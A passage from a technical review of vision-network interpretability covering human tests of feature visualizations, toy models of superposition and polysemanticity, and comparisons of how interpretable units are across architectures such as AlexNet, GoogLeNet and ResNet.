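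The results of the 2023 comparison fit this explanation. With synthetic references, people's scores tended to be lower for networks that classified ImageNet more accurately. With photographs as references there was no such relationship. If the units themselves had become harder to understand, scores should have fallen with both kinds of reference. At least part of the decline therefore probably comes from the pictures. (An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better with synthetic references than the ordinary version, but photographs were still more helpful for both.)

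### Do the pictures help people?

In a forced-choice experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people picked the photograph that activated a unit more. The researchers designed the experiment to get the best possible performance from synthetic pictures and included photographs only as a baseline for comparison, so they were surprised when people scored ten percentage points higher with photographs. People were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. The advantage held in most layers. In the second experiment, scores with photographs stayed about the same, while scores with synthetic pictures fell to 72%.

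This comparison may favour photographs, because the images that participants had to judge were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how units respond to natural images. That is a fair answer if we want to predict how a network behaves in use, but less so if we want to know everything that could activate a unit.

The elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues identified might also explain part of the photographs' lead, since elimination is probably easier when the weakly activating references contain recognisable objects. It cannot explain the whole lead, because photographs were also ahead by 73% to 64% when participants saw only one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones.

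Synthetic pictures should do better in a test of what causes a unit to respond, such as the dog or the tennis ball in the earlier example. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

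The study recruited 323 people online and analysed data from 50 in each of five groups. Four groups each saw nine references: synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw none.

| Task | Synthetic pictures | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | About 50% |
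| Same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Same task, one strongly activating reference | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Predict the effect of covering part of a photograph | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

All four kinds of reference helped a little, and none was significantly better than the others. Mixing two kinds did not help more than either kind alone, although researchers often look at both together. Even the two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would have scored about 63% without any references.

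Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no sign that synthetic pictures are better for separating causes from coincidences. But the test is coarse, because a square of fixed size can't cover a feature exactly and the two activations were close for some pairs. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. They also scored low with every kind of reference, so we can't blame the pictures alone. The units may have been hard to understand, or the task may have been too difficult.

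### Do pictures and photographs take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues compared how the network processes visualizations with how it processes photographs. They used GoogLeNet's output units because we already know what those should detect. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

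For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They then put the results on a common scale:

S = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_picture is the correlation between a visualization and photographs of its class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.23 between a cat visualization and a cat photograph. Then S is (0.23 - 0.20) / (0.50 - 0.20), or 0.1, so the visualization is barely more similar to a cat photograph than an aeroplane photograph is.

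S was close to zero in about the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Even there, similar activations do not prove that the network computed them in the same way.

Visualizations probably shouldn't be expected to reach a value of 1, because photographs of a class share backgrounds and accompanying objects that a good visualization ought to leave out. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a picture may differ from photographs in its edges and simple textures. But the middle layers of GoogLeNet contain detectors for parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should activate the ones for paws and ears. The result is direct evidence of a problem with pictures of output units. It doesn't measure the reliability of pictures of hidden units, which are fewer layers away from the pixels and for which nobody knows in advance what the picture should show.

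Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest activation, 10, and its lowest, 0. Guessing 5 for every other image gives an error of at most 5. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller maximum error. One unit might be near 0 everywhere except close to its best image, while another unit with the same best and worst images might be near 10 everywhere except close to its worst. The two images also don't guarantee that we can tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong assumptions, such as that the unit's activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

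The theorem describes the worst case, and trained units may be much better behaved. People who scored 82% with synthetic references had clearly learned something from them. But the theorem explains why that success needs testing for each kind of unit. Top-activating photographs alone have much the same weakness, since they also show only an extreme.

Someone with access to a network can also deliberately make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses, and other evidence to confirm them.

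### Newer methods

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, removes excess high frequencies by fixing the strength of every wave. It writes the image's Fourier transform as r · e^(iφ), where r holds the strengths of the waves and φ their phases, which determine where the peaks and troughs fall. It sets r to the average over ImageNet and searches only over φ:

φ* = argmax E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))]

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random crop with added noise, and E is the average over many of these crops. The method leaves φ free because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

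Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people with a version of the covered-photograph task, using output units from VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The odds of a correct answer were about 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO pictures as with none, depending on whether the pictures faded out unimportant areas. The older Fourier pictures did not help significantly. This shows that MACO improves on the older pictures for output units, which stood for classes such as peacock and broccoli, but the experiment did not test hidden units. It also did not compare MACO with photographs, since no group saw photographs in place of the generated pictures. Fel and colleagues add that a picture may need an unnatural spectrum to reveal that a network relies on a spurious pattern.

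*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of activations instead of maximising a unit's activation. It records how activations in earlier layers are distributed for the image patches that activate the unit most, then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations are distributed similarly. An image with the same eye repeated fifty times would not match, because too many positions would have strong activations. The method also weights activations by how much they contribute to the unit, so that grass behind a bird has less influence on the picture of a beak detector.

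The researchers tested whether the network recognised pictures of its output units. ResNet-50 assigned VITAL's pictures to the intended class 99.9% of the time, but MACO's only 29% of the time. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other networks recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures they made from a newer version of ResNet. The two tests differ, but the large gap suggests that the quality of MACO's pictures depends heavily on the network and settings.

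In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's pictures of hidden units also received higher ratings than MACO's for how well they matched the patches that activated those units most. This test favours VITAL, which uses such patches to make its pictures. A close match shows that the picture summarises the patches well, but if the patches are misleading, the picture may be too. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL also did best in a second study, which followed the protocol of Fel and colleagues' experiment.

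Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose drawing a range of images instead of searching for one extreme. They give each image x the probability

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where p(x) is its probability as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation, β controls how much activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β equal to 1, an image a billion times less likely than a photograph would need about 21 more units of activation to be drawn equally often. This discourages speckle without forbidding it. The researchers applied the method to features of the vision model DINOv3. In practice p comes from a diffusion model, so the old question of what the prior contributes remains.

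### Telling a bad picture from a garbled unit

The quickest check is to look at photographs that activate the unit, including some ranked below the top ones. If they share an obvious pattern and the synthetic picture doesn't show it, the picture is at fault. This happened with the CoinRun layer whose visualizations were clouds of colour.

Recording how strongly the picture activates the unit also helps. If it activates the unit less than ordinary photographs do, the search has failed, and the picture is weak evidence about the unit. The human-figure feature in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* reached activations of 6.7 and 3.4 at the two peaks with readable pictures, but only 1.8 at the peak with plain ones. However, a high activation isn't enough to make a picture trustworthy, because speckle can also activate a unit strongly.

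If the activation is high but the picture is unreadable, researchers can repeat the search with other starting points, penalties and priors. Details that appear with only one method probably come from that method, so those that recur across methods are better candidates for what the unit detects. Researchers can test these details by adding them to photographs, or covering them where they already appear, and measuring the change in activation.

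Sometimes the photographs have no obvious pattern in common either. Better pictures may then reveal a consistent feature that nobody had thought of, as with the high-low frequency detectors. Or they may clearly show several distinct things, as they do for GoogLeNet's unit for cats and cars, because the unit itself responds to more than one kind of thing.

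## Why does one unit respond to several unrelated things?

The GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats and cars is surprising only if we expect each unit to have a single meaning. The next layer can use any combination of units, so features could lie along any direction. Researchers have tested whether features tend to line up with units, and the answer affects which explanations of units that respond to unrelated things are plausible.

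### Are single units special?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued that meaning is in the whole space of a layer's activations rather than in individual units. They found the images that most activated single units, then those that most activated random directions, which are combinations of units with random weights. They did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, using images that neither network had trained on. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. For example, one unit in the digit network favoured digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left.

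But they judged the images by eye and looked only at the highest-ranked ones. In a late layer, images of the same class tend to have similar activations, so if one of them ranks highly along a direction, several others probably will too. Even a meaningless direction could therefore have a coherent set of top images.

In 2017, Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test with Network Dissection. They took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and multiplied their activations by a random orthogonal matrix. This rotates the space without stretching it, so no information is lost, but each of the 256 new "units" is a random combination of all the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, whereas the two counts should have been about equal if typical directions were as meaningful as units. With partial rotations, the count fell further as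 the rotation increased. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and found a drop in both.

The rotation barely changed how useful the layer was. Zhou and colleagues froze a scene network up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the three layers above it from scratch, once with a random rotation in between and once without. The original network classified 50.3% of scenes correctly. After retraining, accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. The layer after the rotation starts with a weighted sum, and suitable weights can undo any rotation. We therefore can't use accuracy to judge whether people can name a layer's units.

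One example also suggests how the earlier study went wrong. In the rotated layer, the top images for the best head detector looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset the detector overlapped less with labelled heads than the best single unit did.

The experiment compared units only with random directions, so some carefully chosen directions could still be more interpretable than units. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *From superposition to sparse codes* that, in their earlier work on convolutional networks, linear combinations of units were on average more interpretable than individual units. Units are therefore much more interpretable than random directions, but apparently not the most interpretable directions available.

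### Why the activation function matters

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when we should expect features to line up with individual units. If only weighted sums connect one layer to the next, we could multiply the first layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, and the network would compute the same outputs. Nothing then distinguishes the original coordinates from the new ones, so there is no reason for a feature to lie along any of them.

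ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately. If two units have values of 3 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the values become about 2.83 and 1.41. Both are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. The result depends on which directions the ReLU acts along, and this makes the neuron basis, the description of the layer by its individual units, special.

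Aligning a feature with one unit also helps because the unit's bias can then act as a threshold, keeping the unit at zero until the feature is clearly present. If the feature is spread over many units, each ReLU cuts off part of it, along with parts of whatever else those units carry. Elhage and colleagues add that a special basis encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it.

If features' directions don't line up with the units, a unit can respond to several features even when the layer has enough units for all of them. Suppose a layer has two units and two features, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units. Both units then respond to both features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that this is not superposition, because rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features perfectly.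 They define superposition by the overlap between the features' directions, which stays the same under any rotation, and require that the features can still be recovered despite the overlap.

### How a layer can hold more features than it has units

In a layer with m units, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store additional features. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a small model whose features they had defined themselves. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

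h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The i-th column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the hidden layer. Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance Iᵢ of its feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Written out for feature i, the value that goes into the final ReLU is

(Wᵢ · Wᵢ) xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features j. This sum is the interference, the part of the reading for feature i that comes from other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but then the model can hold only m features.

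Without the final ReLU, storing extra features is never worth the interference, so the best model keeps only the m most important features, where m is the number of hidden dimensions. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity, or how rarely features are present. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 5 hidden dimensions on 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the model kept the top five. As features became rarer, the model stored more of them, and the less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did.

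An example with two features and one dimension shows why. The model can store the features in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and use a ReLU to read the first from positive values of h and the second from negative values. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either absent (0) or present (1), each with probability p of being present. The reading fails only when both features are present and cancel, so the error is 2p². If the model instead gives the dimension to one feature and always reads the other as absent, the error is p. When p is 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, but when p is above 0.5, sharing is worse. Sharing needs the ReLU because the best linear reading would recover only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features were.

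Elhage and colleagues trained models of this size with different sparsities and importances and found three outcomes for the second feature. The model did not store it, stored it in the opposite direction to the first, or stored it instead of the first. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best solution switches where two curves cross.

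### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* illustrates interference between features with a model that has five features and two hidden dimensions. If the features are always present, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the others. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

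Suppose the pentagon is regular, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and every direction has length 1. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for non-neighbours. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the readings before the bias and the ReLU are 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero but leaves the leak of 0.309 into each neighbour, which a bias of −0.309 removes.

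| Features present | Bias | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |
| 1 | −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.309 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.309 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the reading of the feature that is present, from 1 to 0.691. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a feature with a value of 1 is read as 1 and its neighbours as 0. But a value of 0.5 is read as 0.28, and any value below 0.31 is read as 0.

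When two features are present, the result depends on which two. Features 1 and 2 come out correctly, because the leak from each into the other exactly offsets the bias. Features 1 and 3 are both neighbours of feature 2, and their leaks into it add up to 0.618, twice what the bias removes. The model therefore outputs 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent. It outputs zero for features 1 and 3, which are present, because each lowers the other by 0.809 and the bias removes what is left.

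Such errors are tolerable only if they are rare. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and about 2% contain two or more. If each is present half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more. When all five are present with equal values, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is in the same state as when none is present. No method of reading the layer could then tell the two inputs apart, as Shi and colleagues observe of a similar arrangement with three features.

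The pentagon also shows how superposition produces mixed units, because its five feature directions cannot all line up with two units. If we turn the pentagon so that feature 1 lies along the first unit, that unit also responds to features 2 and 5, at 0.309 each, while the second unit responds to feature 2 at 0.951 and feature 3 at 0.588. Other rotations change the mixture but cannot remove it.

The same picture cannot apply unchanged to the output of a convolutional layer. The toy model has no ReLU on its hidden layer, so its hidden values can be negative. After a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, so no two activation vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. This rules out opposite pairs and pentagons as patterns of activation, and the next layer must use negative weights and biases to separate overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their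 results carry over to real networks.

Another doubt is whether features are directions at all. If they were, scaling up a layer's activations should change how strongly a feature is present but not which feature it is. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that in a nonlinear network, scaling the activations can switch units in later layers on or off. Weak features disappear in the pentagon, which is a mild example of this.

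### Cars among the dogs

The best-known evidence from a real network comes from GoogLeNet units that Olah and colleagues traced in *Zoom In*. One unit in layer 4c detects cars. Its incoming weights show that it combines windows in the upper part of its field of view with wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, 4d, this unit connects strongly to a number of units that seem to respond mainly to other things, especially dogs, rather than to another dedicated car detector.

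The network had already formed a clean car detector, so an inability to form one can't explain the mixing in 4d. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing saves units for more important purposes and does little harm because cars and dogs seldom appear together. Later layers can still tell them apart if a car activates a different combination of units from a dog. Suppose one kind of dog raises unit A to 1, another kind raises unit B to 1, and a car raises both to 0.7. A later unit that computes A + B − 1 will be at 0 for either kind of dog alone and at 0.4 for a car. It will also fire if both kinds of dog are present, the same sort of error as the false signal in the pentagon.

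This example fits superposition well but is not conclusive. To show that 4d holds more features than units, someone would have to identify more than 528 features in it. We also can't tell from the weights whether a smaller share of the units would be mixed if the layer were wider.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already found mixed units in the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional layers in an image classifier. Searches for an image that excited one such unit often ended in the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, even when they started from different images. The mixture therefore probably didn't come from an unlucky choice of starting image.

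### Sharing as a division of capacity

Superposition explains how features can share units, but not which features will do so. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a problem of dividing a limited resource. They define the capacity that a model gives to feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum now includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the model ignores has a capacity of 0. In the pentagon, each feature has 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²), or 0.4. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, and in the pentagon they reach this limit, since five times 0.4 is 2.

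The best way to divide capacity among features is to put it wherever a little more would reduce the loss most. Under this division, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a dimension to itself if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even once it has the whole dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less.

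Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a model that computes a weighted sum of squared features. A feature of importance vᵢ shares dimensions if

2λ / (k − 1) < vᵢ < λ

Here λ is the common gain from extra capacity, and k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually zero but occasionally large. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values all have the same size and are equally likely to be positive or negative, then k is 1/p. For p = 0.25, features share dimensions if their importance is between 0.67λ and λ. For p = 0.05, the lower limit falls to about 0.11λ. If k is 3 or less, each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

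Widening a layer to get rid of mixed units lowers λ. Under the rule, some features that used to share dimensions then get their own, but some that the model used to ignore become worth storing and start to share. A wider layer could therefore have more clean units and still have many mixed ones.

Limited capacity may not fully explain this mixing, even in toy models. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that models with more units also had more monosemantic ones, as the capacity account predicts. But when training started with negative biases, a large fraction of units became monosemantic without increasing the loss, even though there were fewer units than features. At least in that task, some of the mixing came from how training started.

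### Mixing by chance

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed that units can become mixed even when there are enough units for every feature. Their model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden units as features and is trained with a penalty on the size of the activations. At the start, each feature has small random weights to all the units. Training strengthens large weights faster than small ones, while the penalty weakens all of them by the same amount. Each feature therefore tends to end up represented by a single unit, the one to which its initial weight was largest.

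By chance, two features may have their largest weights on the same unit. With m units, the probability of this is 1/m for any pair. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the final ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of mixed units is about

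n²/2 × 1/(2m) = n² / 4m

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range of widths roughly agreed with it. Superposition should no longer be necessary once there is one unit per feature, but mixing becomes unlikely only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features.

It is uncertain how well this applies to convolutional networks. The model saw only one feature at a time in training, and a reader of Lecomte and colleagues' report predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. They replied that unrelated features seldom appear together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed measuring. They also acknowledge that the penalty they used is not very common. Their mixed units represent one feature with positive values and another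 with negative ones, which is impossible after a ReLU. GoogLeNet's cat and car unit instead responds positively to both. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that such a mixture could survive if other units supplied enough context to tell the two apart.

The later workshop version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), adds that noise in the units can have the same effect as the penalty. Chance and a shortage of units could both contribute in the same network, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) treats the two explanations as complementary.

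### Protection against noise

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, put more emphasis on noise as a cause. Many networks are trained with dropout, which sets a random fraction of the units to zero at each step. If only one unit carries a feature, dropout sometimes erases the feature completely. A network can avoid this by spreading each feature over several units, so that the remaining units still identify it. Unless the layer has many spare units, each unit will then carry parts of several features.

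The benefit of redundancy grows with depth. Suppose a layer can carry an amount of information C and dropout erases a fraction D of its units. Without redundancy, C(1 − D)ᴺ survives N dropout layers, while with ideal error correction C(1 − D) survives, however many layers there are. With 20% dropout and five layers, 33% of the information survives without redundancy and 80% with ideal error correction.

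Noise should therefore spread each feature over more units but reduce the number of features a layer can store, because redundancy takes up room. Marshall and Kirchner tested the prediction about redundancy in a convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input images. More dropout concentrated the variation in the activations in fewer directions, a sign of redundancy. They did not measure how many units were polysemantic, so the experiment supports only the first half of their explanation, that noise increases redundancy.

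### What training on labels leaves undetermined

Klindt and colleagues assume that each image results from a set of underlying variables, such as whether an elephant is present. They use identifiability theory, which studies when the variables behind some data can be recovered from the data alone. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify images must represent these variables up to a linear map. Each variable then has its own direction, but the theory doesn't determine which one, so by default we should expect each unit to respond to a mix of variables. If there are more variables than units, the directions must also overlap.

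If a representation is linear, the activations for an image of two things should be close to the sum of the activations for each thing alone. Klindt and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer with generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both, and with photographs of a dog, a cat and both. Over ten such examples, the sum resembled the activations for the combined image significantly more than a baseline did. The raw pixels showed no such effect.

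The theory relies on the strong assumptions that the network reaches the best possible solution and that the variables can be recovered from the activations. With fewer units than variables, recovery requires further restrictions, such as few variables being active at once. The theory also can't explain the rotation experiment on its own. If every linear arrangement were equally likely, conv5's units should have been no easier to name than random directions, but they were far easier. Something else must account for the difference, and the ReLU is the obvious candidate.

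### Which predictions have researchers tested?

The explanations make different predictions about what should happen when a layer gets wider, features get rarer or training gets noisier.

| Explanation | Wider layer | Rarer features | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features at an angle to the units | No effect expected | No effect expected | No prediction |
| Superposition and capacity | Sharing ends when every useful feature has a unit | More sharing | No prediction |
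| Chance at the start of training | Mixed units decline in proportion to 1/width | Mixtures last, because the features seldom meet | Can cause mixing |
| Error correction | Less need to pack features tightly | Each feature needs less room | Each feature spreads over more units |
| Identifiability | Overlap is avoidable once units match variables | Variables are easier to recover | No prediction |

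The rotation experiment, the clearest test in a convolutional network, shows that training does not leave features at random angles to the units. Random angles therefore can't fully explain why one unit responds to several unrelated things. Features could still be slightly misaligned with the units, which might account for some of the mixing.

The evidence on width is less helpful, because superposition and chance both predict more clean units in a wider layer. Zhou and colleagues found more unique detectors when they tripled the width of AlexNet's layers, but no significant increase beyond that. Network Dissection also records only a unit's best label, so a layer can gain unique detectors without losing any mixed units. A better test would count the mixed units at several widths. If chance were the main cause, their number should halve each time the width doubled, even in layers with far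 more units than features. But the test would require an estimate of the number of features, which nobody knows for photographs.

Researchers have tested the effect of sparsity mainly in toy models, where they can set how often each feature occurs. In a photograph collection, they can count how often dogs and cars appear together, but not the frequency of every feature a network might use.

Results on noise in convolutional networks are mixed. Marshall and Kirchner's autoencoder became more redundant with more dropout, as they predicted. But Zhou and colleagues found fewer object detectors and more texture detectors in an AlexNet trained without dropout. If dropout made units harder to interpret, removing it should have helped. The standard AlexNet uses dropout only in its fully connected layers, however, so this comparison is weak evidence about noise within the convolutional layers.

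Lecomte and colleagues asked in 2023 whether most of the mixing in real networks is necessary or incidental, and the question remains open. Researchers can't tell why a unit has mixed responses from the responses alone, as Shi and colleagues wrote in 2026. To demonstrate superposition in a trained layer, researchers would have to recover more features from it than it has units.

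## Which architectures have more interpretable units?

If a shortage of units causes mixing, a network's design should affect how many of its units people can understand. Networks differ in their number of layers, units per layer, filter sizes and connections between layers. Researchers have studied how these choices affect features since at least 2014, and some of their results appear to contradict each other.

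### A fault in AlexNet's first two layers

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) traced some poor features in AlexNet to particular design choices. It worked backwards through the network from strong activations to the pixels that had caused them. The first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer features contained aliasing, the false patterns that result from sampling a signal too coarsely.

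The aliasing came from the four-pixel step between placements of a filter. Suppose a first-layer filter passes over stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Before the ReLU, its output also repeats every 5 pixels, but the network computes it only at every fourth pixel. The values at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 come from five different points in the cycle, and the sequence starts again at pixel 20. The second layer therefore receives the kind of signal that stripes repeating every 20 pixels would produce. In general, output computed every s pixels can represent only patterns that repeat every 2s pixels or more, so the limit is 8 pixels for a step of four and 4 pixels for a step of two.

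Zeiler and Fergus halved the step between filter positions in AlexNet's first layer and reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The first layer then had more distinctive features and fewer "dead" ones, and the aliasing disappeared from the second layer. The network also became more accurate, with the correct label missing from its five best guesses for 16.5% of images, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet.

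They judged the features by eye. They also limited the size of the filters' weights during training, because a few filters otherwise dominated the first layer, and added connections in later layers that AlexNet's designers had left out to split the network across two graphics processors. Some of the improvement may come from these changes. The aliasing, however, results directly from the step size, so that part of the diagnosis is convincing. A shortage of units doesn't explain this kind of garbling.

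### Two rankings that disagree

Zhou and colleagues later applied Network Dissection to five architectures and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. (VGG is a plain stack of small filters, while ResNet and DenseNet add shortcuts that carry earlier activations past some of the layers.) VGG had the most unique detectors per unit. But when Zimmermann and colleagues computed the machine interpretability score (MIS) for 835 networks in 2024, GoogLeNet had the highest score.

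| Comparison | Networks | Units included | Summary | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, count | 5 designs | Last convolutional layer | Number of different concepts detected | ResNet |
| Network Dissection, ratio | 5 designs | Last convolutional layer | Different concepts per unit | VGG |
| Forced-choice test with people | 9 | 84 random units per network | Average share of correct answers | No clear winner |
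| MIS | 835 | Nearly all layers | Average score per unit | GoogLeNet |

Part of the disagreement comes from how each method summarises a network. Suppose half of the units in any layer are detectors, and each detects one of 100 concepts at random. A layer of 256 units has 128 detectors, which cover about 72 concepts on average, or 0.28 concepts per unit. A layer of 2,048 units has 1,024 detectors, which cover practically all 100 concepts, or 0.05 per unit. The wide layer has a higher count but a lower ratio, although a typical unit is equally interpretable in both. These are the widths of the last convolutional layers in AlexNet and ResNet-152, the version of ResNet in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues warn that their count may favour large networks.

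But width can't explain the whole ranking. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 units, half as many as GoogLeNet's, but it had more unique detectors.

Averaging over units avoids the problem of width but doesn't account for units that detect the same concept. A network consisting of a thousand excellent dog detectors would have a very high MIS, but Network Dissection would count only one concept.

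The two methods also cover different layers. Zhou and colleagues compared only the last convolutional layers, because they found that detectors for nameable things are most common there. In GoogLeNet this is layer 5b, whose feature visualizations are mostly collages that people can't name. The detectors for wheels and leashed dogs that helped give the network its reputation are several layers earlier, so this comparison leaves them out. Network Dissection also has no label for curves, but GoogLeNet's curve detectors could score well on the MIS.

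Both rankings can therefore be right. ResNet's last layer covers more of the concepts on a particular list, while the top-activating images of GoogLeNet's units are, on average, easier to match with one another. Neither result shows which network is more interpretable in every sense. Colin and colleagues add that comparing single units can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

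### Larger networks are no easier to understand

Larger networks might have clearer units because a network with more units has less need to store several features in one. Networks trained on larger datasets also make decisions more like people's, which might mean that they rely on features people recognise. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2023 forced-choice experiment to test whether larger networks and datasets make units clearer.

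The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. Some pairs differed mainly in one respect, such as ResNet-50 and a version with wider layers. The 767 units tested showed no benefit from larger networks or larger datasets. With photographs as references, scores were around 80% for all nine networks, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. Networks whose decisions were more like those of people did not score higher either.

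The researchers chose the number of units so that they could reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically important. The experiment could easily have missed small differences, so "little difference" means that large gaps are unlikely but doesn't show that the networks are equal.

The researchers also chose units differently for different designs. For most convolutional networks, they used units from convolutional layers, normalization layers (which rescale activations) and the outputs of blocks with shortcuts. For GoogLeNet, they used only the last layers of each module, as in earlier studies. Normalization layers had slightly lower scores in the 2024 study, so leaving them out may have given GoogLeNet a small advantage.

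Evidence from 2026 on model size is limited and concerns transformers. Colin and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of the same vision transformer, both trained on labelled images. People located features better in the larger one, scoring 86 versus 80.3, but their descriptions fitted the images equally well in both. The researchers found these features with sparse autoencoders and looked for twice as many in the larger network, so the comparison doesn't show whether its single units are clearer.

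### A tail of garbled units

The 2024 study was large enough to detect smaller differences. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The networks differed mainly in their least interpretable units. Their most interpretable units scored about the same, with the 95th percentile close to 0.95 in most networks.

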